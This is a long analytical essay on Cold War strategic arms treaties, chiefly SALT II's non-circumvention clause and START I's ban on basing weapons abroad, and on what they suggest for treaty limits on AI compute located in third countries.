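# Bans on basing strategic weapons abroad and their use as a model for AI compute in third countries

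## Strategic launchers, AI data centres and limits based on location

From the 1970s until early 2026, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons by agreement, including where the weapons could be based. START I, a 1991 treaty, barred both countries from basing the weapons it covered outside their own territory. A future treaty on artificial intelligence could place a similar limit on AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and operate AI models, and the power and networks that run them. Such a location-based limit would allow, cap or forbid AI compute according to where it physically stands. The analogy is appealing because the largest data centres are about as easy to spot from orbit as a missile field. Its weakness is that data centres, unlike missile silos, can be rented to foreign customers.

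### What the nuclear treaties counted

In the treaties, these weapons are called strategic offensive arms. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Its launcher is whatever it is fired from, usually an underground concrete silo and sometimes a heavy truck or a rail car. A missile submarine carries its missiles in upright tubes, and each tube counts as a launcher. A heavy bomber is an aircraft with the range to deliver nuclear bombs or cruise missiles to the other side's territory.

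The *SALT II Text* (1979) covers land-based launchers of missiles that can fly more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union. It defines bombers mostly by a list, which names the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev, and also includes any later type that could do the same job.

Launchers were counted because they were easier to keep track of than missiles, which can be moved and stored in sheds. A silo takes a long time to dig and stays where it is. When Washington was preparing its first START proposals, the Congressional Research Service (1982), the research arm of the US Congress, warned against cutting missiles while leaving their launchers intact, because without inspections or some new means of checking, either side could secretly load extra missiles into the empty silos and tubes.

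Inspections were not available in the early years, so negotiators of the first agreements, in 1972, put a great deal of research into checking compliance without access to the other side's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. They settled on "national technical means", the treaties' term for photographic satellites, radars and electronic listening posts that each country ran for itself. The limits were based on what those instruments could detect. The 1972 agreement stopped the building of new ICBM silos and capped submarine launch tubes but did not limit warheads, so both sides kept fitting more warheads to each missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

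Verification by satellite depended partly on cooperation from the side being observed. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and not to hide their forces in ways that would impede verification. SALT II also required visible differences between aircraft that counted toward its limits and similar ones that did not. For instance, the Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 Myasishchev bombers used as tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force, so that observers could see that they could no longer serve as bombers.

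The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes rules that keep all restricted weapons at specified sites as a "collateral constraint", one that makes the main limit easier to check. Under New START, the last of these treaties, each side listed the facilities where it kept missiles that were not in launchers. Even one such missile at an unlisted facility was a violation, so an analyst who found it did not have to work out the other side's total first. This is probably the most useful way that a location rule can support a numerical limit.

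Satellites could count launchers, but these were still only a rough proxy for warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) explains that under START I, each party counted the other's launchers, assumed that every one held a missile, and multiplied by a number of warheads agreed in advance for that type. This method undercounted the weapons on bombers. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as a single warhead, though it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. The rules also overcounted some launchers, as a US State Department fact sheet, *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, shows. The American total still included empty silos that had once held the retired Peacekeeper missile, and 96 tubes on four converted submarines that could no longer hold ballistic missiles. Both governments accepted these inaccuracies because they cared more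 about being able to check the count than about its precision.

Three treaties matter for what follows, and none of them binds anyone today.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979. It capped each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, falling to 2,250. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022), neither country ratified the treaty, but both honoured its terms until 1986, when President Reagan abandoned it over alleged Soviet violations.

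START I was signed in 1991, took effect in late 1994 and expired in December 2009. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under the counting rules above, and added on-site inspections to satellite monitoring.

New START, in force from February 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. It also replaced the assumed number of warheads on each missile with a declared number, which inspectors could check on a missile picked at random. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) records that the treaty was extended for five years in 2021 and that Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

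New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Xiaodon Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported Russia's assurance that it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Anyone who borrows from these treaties can draw on a record of several decades, but the treaties are no longer in force.

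### AI compute and how to measure it

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the model's output. The work is too large for one chip, so developers split it among thousands, which need very fast connections because they constantly exchange results. A group of AI chips networked to work on one task is called a cluster, and it usually sits in one data centre or on one campus. The same machines can also run finished models for users, and the two uses look much alike from the outside.

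The simplest way to measure a cluster is to count its chips. Chips differ a lot in computing power, so analysts convert the counts into H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip, to compare very different sites. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

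Electricity use is the easiest measure of a data centre to judge from outside, since substations and cooling plant are large and stand in the open. Builders now describe the biggest sites in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In July 2026 James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a site of that size, filled it entirely with Chinese chips and switched part of it on. But a site's power supply only sets an upper limit on its computing. The owner may have filled only half the halls, and a gigawatt yields less computing on inefficient chips than on good ones. Somebody who knows only the power supply can't tell how much computing a site holds, much as a Cold War analyst looking at a closed silo lid couldn't tell what was inside.

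Training computation measures the work done instead of the equipment. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 H100s manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Over 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds, that comes to roughly 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster half the size would take 200 days to do the same work. A cap on chips therefore slows a training run of a given size but does not rule it out. Satellites cannot photograph the operations that a cap on FLOP would limit.

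Amanda Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that in July 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large AI data centres, in operation or under construction. They represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or some 27% of deployed AI compute, which implies that the equivalent of more than 30 million H100s was in smaller or untracked sites. Treating data centres like missile silos would therefore be difficult, because a list of 60 sites would miss most of the stock. However, the largest sites are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at that site alone by the end of 2028, more than two-fifths of the July 2026 total for all tracked sites. If the concern is the training of the most advanced models, the share of compute in the biggest clusters also matters more than the share elsewhere.

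### Host, owner, operator and tenant

A missile silo in North Dakota clearly belongs to the United States, because the US government owns it, American crews run it, and it stands on American soil. A data centre can be harder to assign to one country, because its owner, operator and location may not all be American, or all from any other single country.

In a hypothetical case, a cluster of 50,000 chips stands outside Lisbon, which makes Portugal the host state. The owner is a Dutch investment fund, which paid for the chips. The operator is an American cloud company, which employs the technicians, manages the network and can cut off customers. The tenant is a Japanese AI developer, which rents computing time and trains its model from Tokyo. Each firm also has a home state, the country of its headquarters, so four governments have some connection to the cluster. If a treaty capped national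 totals of AI compute, any of the four might have to count the cluster toward its own total, and each could plausibly argue that it should count toward another country's.

Real sites also divide the roles. At Stargate New Mexico, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Both companies are American and the site is in the United States, so the split would make no difference under a treaty that counted by country, although it would in the Lisbon case.

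### Why some writers want AI sites out in the open

Chips are easier to track across borders than ideas or software because they are physical objects that somebody has to ship, house and power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore propose that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. They want sellers to record where every high-end chip goes, and cameras with tamper-evident seals to confirm that declared chips stay where their owners declared them. They write that undeclared data centres are easy to find in satellite images. That seems right for a gigawatt campus in a desert, but much less certain for the smaller sites that hold most of the world's chips. They also suggest that chips could report their position by timing signals from known landmarks. This method is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres,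 but that is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, and so to apply a limit by country.

These proposals rest on an argument about deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards AI far more capable than people endangers its rivals, because it may either keep control of the system and dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals will therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and since every major power can foresee this, none should dare to start one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It rests on the claim that large data centres are vulnerable. A rival could spy on one, corrupt its training runs, attack its cooling or power supply and, at the extreme, hit it with missiles, while burying it would make construction take three to five times as long.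 To keep the standoff from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites away from cities, and inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves consumers. The main objection is that a state may pick the wrong target. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a government that mistakenly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. The government fires missiles at the building and risks nuclear escalation.

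Declaring sites would partly answer that objection, because a government with a list of its rival's large clusters, and some right to inspect them, has less need to guess. The same paper also predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many places will at some point make big data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier, though it gives no date. No list of sites can solve that problem. Sites are still worth declaring while the leading developers keep building single sites with millions of chips, but a treaty that listed only giant campuses would become less effective as the work spread out.

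Hendrycks and colleagues give rivals a reason to want each other's large clusters in known places, where they can see them, count them and, in a crisis, threaten them. They do not propose a cap on compute by territory, and they are scornful of moratorium treaties that nobody can verify. Their argument is simplest to apply when a country's compute stands on its own soil, as its missile silos did. But a developer can train a model in a country where it has no staff, and American firms are already putting large clusters in the Gulf states. A threat against such offshore compute is a threat against the host, which may have no part in the rivalry and may be on good terms with both sides. A treaty would run into the same trouble even if nobody threatened an attack, because a limit on what stands on a party's soil leaves open how to treat a cluster that its firms put somewhere else.

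## What SALT II did and did not say about weapons abroad

SALT II had no article forbidding either country to base strategic weapons abroad. People often cite it for such a rule, perhaps because START I had one and the two treaties covered much the same weapons. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), which prints the articles together with the agreed statements, the phrase "national territory" occurs only in Article XVI, on giving notice of missile launches. SALT II did freeze missile silos where they stood, which had part of the effect of a basing ban. It also committed both sides not to circumvent its limits, and the negotiators argued for years over how much that commitment should cover.

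### Why silos stayed at home

In Article IV(1) each side promised not to start building additional fixed ICBM launchers, and in Article IV(2) not to relocate the ones it had. Neither paragraph mentions foreign soil, but together they left both sides no lawful way to put a silo abroad, because every silo in 1979 was in the United States or the Soviet Union. Article IV(8) also barred them from converting launchers for shorter-range land-based missiles into ICBM launchers. Otherwise a party could have built a medium-range site in an allied country and upgraded it later.

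This worked only for fixed launchers. A Protocol, printed after the treaty in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, banned the deployment of mobile ICBM launchers until the end of 1981. After that, mobile launchers would count towards each side's total, and only those for the heaviest missiles would stay banned. So from 1982 either side could have based a mobile launcher for light ICBMs in an allied country without breaching Article IV. The gap probably mattered little, because an ICBM can reach its target from home and its owner gains little by moving it closer.

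The silo freeze is also a poor model for data centres. It kept silos out of third countries only by stopping new silos everywhere, so a compute treaty that copied it would have to halt all construction of large data centres.

### What could still go abroad

SALT II did not stop submarines and heavy bombers from using foreign bases. Article VI applied the limits to weapons in service, in storage or under repair, wherever they were, so submarine launch tubes and bombers abroad still counted towards their owner's total. Neither side could use foreign bases to get around the limits. American missile submarines had operated from Holy Loch in Scotland since 1961 and could continue to do so under SALT II.

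Most weapons of less than intercontinental range did not count toward SALT II's limits. These included American nuclear weapons stationed close enough to strike the Soviet Union, such as the F-111 bombers in England. Soviet negotiators called these forward-based systems. The Soviet Union also had uncounted weapons, notably the SS-20, a medium-range missile that could hit Western Europe from Soviet soil. Apart from banning launchers on the seabed and weapons in orbit, SALT II placed very few restrictions on where either side put its weapons.

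Events in Cuba in 1970, during the first round of arms talks, had shown why foreign bases mattered. That September, American U-2 aircraft photographed new barracks and a Soviet submarine tender, a floating workshop, in the harbour of Cienfuegos on Cuba's southern coast. Soviet missile submarines normally spent much of each voyage sailing between their home port and their patrol area. With a base in Cuba, the same fleet could have kept more submarines within range of American cities without changing its count of launchers.

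No treaty covered the case, so Washington relied on the understanding that ended the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had agreed then to remove its offensive weapons from Cuba, but the two governments had never written down what that meant for submarines. The White House warned publicly that it would view a strategic base in the Caribbean "with the utmost seriousness". In October it gave Moscow its own definition, which ruled out any facility in Cuba for servicing ships or submarines armed with nuclear missiles. The Soviet news agency denied that the Soviet Union was building a base.

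The Soviet Union stopped short of building a full base in Cuba, but its submarines kept visiting Cuban ports, and in 1972 one carried ballistic missiles. Each visit reopened the question of how long a submarine could stay, and how much support it could receive, before the visit counted as basing. The United States was also asking the Soviet Union not to base missile submarines in Cuba while basing its own in Scotland.

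SALT II would not have settled the dispute even if it had been in force, because it did not limit where submarines could be based. A submarine at Cienfuegos would have counted towards the Soviet total, just as it would have at Murmansk. The promise not to circumvent the treaty would not have helped much either, since there was no basing limit to circumvent.

### An express ban in 1972

The two governments already had a model for a ban on deployment abroad in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, which limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles. In Article IX, each side agreed not to transfer these systems or their components to other states, and "not to deploy outside its national territory" the systems the treaty limited. An agreed statement extended the ban on transfer to technical descriptions and blueprints drawn up for building them.

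Neither side gave up much by accepting Article IX. The treaty allowed each country missile defences in only two areas, later one, and neither had any on foreign soil. Even so, the American delegation stated for the record in April 1972, a month before the signing, that the article set no precedent for a treaty on offensive arms, because transferring those was "a far more complex issue".

Seven years later, Article XII of SALT II opened almost word for word like Article IX of the ABM Treaty, including the reference to the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". The operative part is quite different. Each party promises not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner", and the article does not mention transfer or deployment abroad.

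### The draft of November 1975

The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), dated 13 November, records both sides' opening positions and marks each disputed phrase with the side that proposed it. By then the two sides had nearly settled the freeze on silos. They agreed that neither would start building new fixed launchers, and in that paragraph they disagreed only on whether to add the words "land-based".

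Two other articles were Soviet proposals that the American side had not accepted. Draft Article XIII, on non-circumvention, would have barred actions that "could lead to" the agreement being weakened or circumvented through third states or in any other way. Draft Article XIV, on non-transfer, would have barred both sides from giving strategic offensive arms to other states or helping them develop such arms, in particular by supplying components, technical descriptions or blueprints. The last part adopted language that both governments had accepted for missile defences in 1972.

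A non-transfer clause bans giving a listed weapon or its plans to anyone else, so observing a transfer is enough to establish a violation. But it does not cover a weapon that its owner keeps and stations in another country. A non-circumvention clause could cover almost anything, including stationing, but only if the complaining side can show that the act defeats a limit in the treaty. Under the Soviet wording of 1975, a violation would have been fairly easy to show, because the complaining side would have needed to show only that an action might weaken the agreement.

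Neither Soviet article expressly banned basing abroad. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, addressed American bases in a separate request in August 1975, when he asked for an American statement to accompany the non-circumvention article. The United States would promise to stop adding nuclear systems that could reach Soviet territory because of where they were located, and to take steps to reduce them.

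The Soviet side had earlier wanted forward-based systems included in the American total, but it gave that up when President Ford met Leonid Brezhnev at Vladivostok in November 1974. A paper in the Reagan Library lists this among the significant Soviet concessions there. Nine months later Semenov was using the non-circumvention article to ask for cuts in the same weapons. He also announced that his government would raise forward-based systems, and nuclear weapons in third countries, in the next round of talks. On 11 September his American counterpart, U. Alexis Johnson, refused to include either subject in the terms of reference.

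An American planning paper filed with the draft would have dropped both Soviet articles, listing non-transfer and non-circumvention as "postponed". It outlined a smaller agreement that would also have left cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber unrestricted for the time being. The paper is evidence of what Washington was ready to leave out to get a quick deal, but perhaps not of its final view of either article.

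### How Article XII got its wording

The Carter administration, which took office in January 1977, faced the same demands. On 28 March Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that he attached "exceptional importance" to both clauses. According to the Soviet transcript, *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), he again asked the United States not to expand its forward-based forces and to start reducing them. He complained that American negotiators generally responded to the subject with "an indefinite smile", and he wondered aloud whether Moscow had given up too much by dropping the subject.

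By late September Gromyko had become less insistent about the two clauses. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from his meeting with Carter, he listed them among the questions of secondary importance that the delegations in Geneva could settle, although he still maintained that the agreement would not be effective without them.

The American position had moved as well. In early October, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* instructed the delegation to keep pressing for its own general non-circumvention clause. If that failed, the delegation could seek permission to add the words about "any other state or states". Carter approved the instructions and wrote beside them that the provision on "non-transfer, etc." should apply to any weapon that SALT II limited or prevented, which suggests he expected it to have some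 effect on transfers. In November Brzezinski told the delegation not to mention the fallback to the Soviet side until a first round of "Quadripartite" discussions had finished, presumably with the allies Britain, France and West Germany.

Gromyko accepted the fallback wording in Moscow on 20 April 1978 but argued that the two sides should also agree on what it meant. Vance reported to Washington that evening, in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, "I replied only that the language speaks for itself". In a second telegram the next day, he noted that the Soviet side still wanted the principles for future talks to refer to "GBS", apparently meaning forward-based systems. The Soviet side got neither an agreed interpretation nor this reference. The joint statement that Carter and Brezhnev signed with the treaty, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists,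 only left each party free to raise any issue it liked in later talks.

The Soviet side got one of its two articles, in a weaker form. The signed text kept the reference to other states but dropped the 1975 language about actions that "could lead to" a weakening of the agreement. A party would now breach the article only by circumventing a provision, and the two governments had deliberately not agreed on what that would involve.

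### Cruise missiles and two readings of one sentence

The ambiguity worried the European allies more than anyone, because they wanted American cruise missiles. A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aircraft and can be launched from a truck, a ship or a plane. Until the end of 1981, the SALT II Protocol barred both parties from deploying land-based or sea-based cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. European governments suspected that the temporary limit would become permanent, and that Moscow would use the non-circumvention clause to stop the United States from sharing the technology.

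*European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, describes the American effort to reassure the allies. At a NATO meeting in December 1977, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told ministers that the United States had made no commitment to withhold technology from its allies. The next day Vance assured them that the Protocol's limits would end when it expired. This calmed the allies for a while, but their doubts returned during 1978. Short-term limits tend to gain legitimacy, and the Soviet side could demand an extension as a condition of the next treaty.

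Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator who had become a leading critic of the treaty, read the clause more broadly than the administration did. In a January 1979 analysis that the Heritage Foundation quotes, he wrote that the clause appeared to ban significant transfers of the weapons the treaty limited. He found it unclear whether the clause also covered components and technology, but he had heard that the Soviets read it to include components, blueprints and directly relevant technology. These are nearly the same items as those in the non-transfer article of 1975. If what Nitze had heard was right, Moscow was claiming under Article XII what it had failed to get as a separate article.

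After the signing, the administration committed itself to a narrow reading of Article XII. It told NATO in June 1979, and told the Senate the same, that the article added nothing to the treaty's other obligations, because any state that signs an agreement is already bound not to circumvent it. The United States had refused a non-transfer clause throughout the talks and would keep deciding allied requests for weapons and technology case by case. Under this reading, a transfer to another country was not in itself a circumvention.

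Under this reading, helping an ally build land-based cruise missiles would have been lawful once the Protocol had lapsed, because no limit on them would have remained to circumvent. It is less clear whether the United States could have given an ally finished missiles before the end of 1981, when it could not yet deploy them itself. The treaty does not settle that question, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

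In July 1980, Carter agreed to sell Britain the Trident I, a submarine-launched missile that SALT II's agreed statements list among the American types carrying several warheads. The United States had not ratified the treaty but was by then observing it as a matter of policy. The Soviet non-transfer article would plainly have forbidden the sale, but it was permissible under the American reading of Article XII.

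### Who loses more from a ban

Geography explains most of this history. The United States had allies along the edges of the Soviet bloc and based aircraft, submarines and missiles on their territory. Apart from Cuba, none of the Soviet Union's allies offered a base much nearer to the American mainland than its own territory, and the United States had already resisted two Soviet attempts to use Cuba. A general ban on nuclear weapons abroad would have taken from the Soviet Union an option it could hardly use, but it would have forced the United States to withdraw weapons it had already deployed and weakened its promise to defend Western Europe.

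Each side also chose the definition of a strategic weapon that suited its position. The Soviets counted a weapon as strategic if it could reach the other superpower's territory from where it was based. By that measure an F-111 in England was strategic and an SS-20 aimed at Hamburg was not, as Gromyko told Vance in 1977. American negotiators preferred to define strategic weapons by range or type, which left out the F-111. According to the Heritage Foundation, European leaders thought Washington had conceded too much to the Soviet view, because the SS-20 was as strategic to a West German as any ICBM.

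The Soviet case had some merit. A bomb dropped on Kyiv by an aircraft based in Suffolk does the same damage as one flown across an ocean, and a treaty that counts only intercontinental weapons gives the side with foreign bases an uncounted reserve. The United States answered that its forces abroad existed to offset Soviet weapons aimed at Europe, which the treaty did not count either. Cutting the American forces but not the Soviet weapons would have left the European allies, who had no part in the negotiations, worse off.

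A ban on offshore compute would divide its parties along similar lines. The country whose firms had built the most abroad would lose the most, so it would have reason to prefer a vague promise against circumvention to a rule about where compute can be located. The states hosting that compute would want to know what had been agreed about them, as NATO's members did. Even START I's ban on basing strategic arms abroad left American fighter-bombers in Europe, because they were not strategic arms under the treaty's terms.

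## START I's ban on basing weapons abroad and its exceptions

In Article V(28) of START I, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, each party promised not to base the strategic offensive arms limited by the treaty outside its national territory. People often attribute this rule to SALT II. The two governments explained it in an annex of 38 *Agreed Statements*, which was as binding as the treaty's articles, and in a pair of letters that had no legal force. They needed the letters because they could not agree whether a Scottish sea loch that American missile submarines had used for thirty years was a base.

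### What Article V(28) covered

The ban applied to the United States and the Soviet Union. After the Soviet collapse, a protocol signed in Lisbon extended the treaty to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The ban placed no obligations on countries that might host the weapons. It also did not need to address private owners, because only the two governments owned strategic missiles and bombers.

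The treaty never defined "strategic offensive arms". Instead, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the American government's commentary, the negotiators listed the systems they meant and defined each broadly enough to cover its replacements. The ban therefore covered ICBMs (including those with conventional warheads), submarine-launched missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, and bombers that could fly more than 8,000 kilometres or carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles. American negotiators again kept forward-based systems out. The ban also excluded 37 Soviet naval aircraft built on the airframe of the Tupolev-95 bomber, although the two delegations agreed in separate letters to restrict where Moscow could base them.

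Future weapons were harder to deal with. Both sides accepted that the treaty would cover a new kind of nuclear arm comparable to the listed ones, but they disagreed about new non-nuclear arms. Either side could raise a doubtful case in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, a standing body of the two governments. The side deploying the new weapon had to try to resolve the objection, but it did not have to delay deployment. Missile types change slowly enough for this to work. AI chips change every year or two, so a treaty that listed them by type would produce such disputes far more often.

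The word "base" caused more trouble than the list of weapons. The annex of definitions, in the U.S. Department of State's *Terms and Their Definitions*, covers 124 terms, including "produce" and "each year", but not "to base" or "national territory". It defines both kinds of base circularly. An air base is a facility where heavy bombers "are based and their operation is supported", and a submarine base is a place where missile submarines are based and supported from the shore.

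The Eighth Agreed Statement partly filled the gap. In it, the parties agreed to base their strategic arms only on their own territory, at permanent bases that were equipped for long-term operation and listed in the treaty's database. A Soviet bomber regiment that moved permanently to an unlisted airfield in Siberia would therefore have violated the statement without leaving the country, unless Moscow added the airfield to the database.

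For land-based missiles, the ban on foreign bases mostly duplicated other rules. Deployed silos were allowed only at ICBM bases. Road-mobile launchers had to stay in restricted areas of at most five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. A missile outside its launcher had to be at a permitted kind of facility or in transit for no more than 30 days. Submarines and bombers spend much of their time in service away from their home bases, so the ban in Article V(28) mattered mainly for them, and all the exceptions in the Eighth Agreed Statement concern them.

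### National territory and Guam

The American commentary lists the fifty states, the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Virgin Islands as American territory. Article V(28) and the agreed statements contain no such list. The commentary leaves out the Northern Mariana Islands, by then an American commonwealth, perhaps because its list was only meant to give the main cases.

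The ban depended on sovereignty over the territory, regardless of distance or military control. The US Air Force could have permanently based a wing of B-52s on Guam, a US territory much closer to Vladivostok than to Honolulu, but not at an airfield it ran in Britain or on Diego Garcia, the Indian Ocean island where it operated under an agreement with the British government.

In the Eighteenth Agreed Statement, the parties recorded that the United States had no heavy bombers permanently based at Andersen Air Force Base on Guam, and so had not listed it as a bomber base. If bombers were ever permanently based there, the base would be added to the database, Soviet inspectors could visit it, and the rules on notifying visits by bombers would apply. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* says the statement was added for emphasis and notes that American bombers used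 Andersen periodically for operations.

A B-52 on a temporary stay in Guam was on national territory, so the notice required for bombers abroad did not apply to it. It was not permanently based there either, so the Soviet side had no right to inspect the airfield. From 2004 to 2020, the US Air Force kept bombers continuously at Andersen, the air base on Guam, by rotating units from the mainland. START I was in force for the first five of those years. The Eighteenth Agreed Statement does not settle whether a continuous presence made up of temporary stays counts as permanent basing.

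### Port visits, flights and bombers abroad

Subparagraph (a) of the Eighth Agreed Statement preserved the rights that both countries already had under international law to sail submarines, fly aircraft and send submarines into foreign ports. The American commentary confirms that these rights covered submarines carrying ballistic missiles. The parties set no limit on the number or length of port visits and required no notice of them. A Soviet missile submarine could have called at a Cuban port again, as one had in 1972, as long as it was only visiting.

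The rules for bombers were more lenient and included a reporting requirement. Subparagraph (b) allowed either party to station heavy bombers abroad temporarily "for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". The American commentary gives conventional military operations against a third state as an example. This example was probably prompted by the B-52 missions flown against Iraq from Britain, Spain and Diego Garcia months before the signing.

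A party that kept bombers abroad for more than 30 days at a time had to inform the other through diplomatic channels before the 30 days ran out. If it had more than 30 bombers abroad at once, it had to give notice within 48 hours.

Suppose the United States flies 12 B-52s to an English airfield on 1 June. It does not have to notify Moscow when they arrive, but if they are going to stay into July, it must do so before the end of 30 June, their thirtieth day there. On 10 June, 18 more bombers land on Diego Garcia. That brings the total abroad to 30, which triggers no additional notice because that requirement applies only to more than 30. On 15 June, one more arrives in Spain. The United States now has 31 bombers abroad and must notify Moscow by 17 June, although none has been away for more than about two weeks. The total covers every foreign airfield, so spreading the bombers among several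 host countries does not avoid the requirement.

The rule is less clear if the bombers rotate. Suppose the 12 aircraft in England fly home on 28 June and 12 others replace them the same day. If the 30 days apply to each aircraft, a new count starts for the replacements and runs until 27 July. If the 30 days apply to the presence of American bombers at the airfield, Washington must still give notice by 30 June. The agreed statement fits either reading, and the American commentary refers to "30 continuous days" without specifying what has to be continuous.

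The parties set no maximum stay, so even after giving notice, a party could keep bombers abroad for as long as it could plausibly call the stay temporary. The agreed statement also did not require a party to report where the bombers were, how many it had sent, or why. Many deployments required no notice at all. For example, the two Russian Tupolev-160s that flew to Venezuela in September 2008 and stayed for about a week were well below both thresholds.

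As under SALT II, a bomber abroad still counted toward its owner's total. It began to count when its airframe left the assembly building (Article III) and counted until its owner eliminated it or removed it from the total by another agreed procedure (Article VII). Its location affected only whether the stay was lawful and whether its owner had to notify the other side.

### The duty to discuss doubtful cases

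The parties expected disputes over terms as loose as "temporary" and "visit". Subparagraph (c) of the Eighth Agreed Statement obliged them to discuss any ambiguity and, if necessary, to give each other information to resolve it. They could do this through diplomats or in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of Certain Correspondence Related to the Treaty* reports that Soviet negotiators insisted in late 1990 on some right to inspect American forces abroad. They got only a statement that the parties "do not rule out the possibility" that clarifications might in certain cases include inspections or visits. According to the American commentary, these could take place outside national territory, but the treaty gave neither side a right to them.

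In the example above, Soviet analysts might have seen B-52s in satellite photographs of the English airfield for six weeks without receiving any notice. The Soviet Union could have raised the matter, and the United States would have had to answer. It might have shown that other B-52s had replaced the first ones in the fourth week. But if the Soviet Union had not believed this, it could not have sent inspectors to check the tail numbers unless the United States agreed. Britain would presumably have had to agree too, since the airfield was on its soil and it was not a party to the treaty.

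### Transfers to third states and Britain's missiles

Without a ban on transfers, a party could easily evade a ban on foreign bases by giving its missiles to an ally to deploy. In the First Agreed Statement, the two sides agreed not to transfer the arms limited by the treaty to third states. The United States had refused such a clause throughout the SALT II talks. The version it accepted in START I was narrower than the 1975 Soviet draft because it did not mention components, technical descriptions or blueprints. It also exempted "patterns of cooperation" that existed between a party and a third state when the treaty was signed.

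The American and Soviet governments acknowledged that the only existing relationship involving transfers of strategic arms was between the United States and Britain. The United States had agreed to supply Trident II submarine-launched missiles for a new class of British submarines, and without the exemption it would have had to break either that agreement or the treaty. American negotiators said they would accept no limits on this cooperation and handed over a formal statement to that effect on 9 December 1989. The United States would store and prepare Britain's spare missiles at King's Bay, Georgia, and let Britain use American test facilities. Britain could put as many warheads on its missiles as it liked without changing the number that START I assigned to the American Trident II.

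This left the Soviet side reasonably worried that if Britain tested a Trident II with more warheads than the treaty allowed on the American version, the United States might learn something it could not lawfully have tested for itself. In July 1990 the chief American negotiator partly addressed this worry by saying that the United States would treat any ICBM or submarine-launched missile fired from American soil as its own and apply all the treaty's limits to it, but that a British missile fired from a British submarine was Britain's business alone. His Soviet counterpart said he was satisfied. The United States also had to notify the Soviet side of transfers made under the exemption.

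The exemption lifted the treaty's bans on transfers and on taking up conflicting international obligations, but it did not mention the basing ban in Article V(28). That could have mattered if anyone had argued that the missiles remained American, because they were on submarines with a home port in Scotland and would have looked a lot like strategic arms based abroad. The American commentary describes a sale, but the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes the missiles as leased from the United States under arrangements made in 1982. The negotiators seem to have avoided the problem by treating a missile aboard a British submarine as British, regardless of who owned it under the contract. A treaty on AI chips would probably need a stated rule for leases, since renting computing power is common and there would be many such cases.

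### Holy Loch

Holy Loch is an inlet on the Firth of Clyde, west of Glasgow. American missile submarines returned there between patrols for repairs and supplies from a tender moored in the loch. Basing there gave them the same advantage that Cienfuegos would have given Soviet submarines.

By late 1990, Holy Loch and inspections abroad were the two unsettled questions about basing in third countries. The United States argued that its submarines operated from the loch for extended periods but had their permanent bases at home. On that view, a submarine's base was the place to which its navy assigned it. The Soviet negotiators argued that what the submarines did at the loch amounted to basing.

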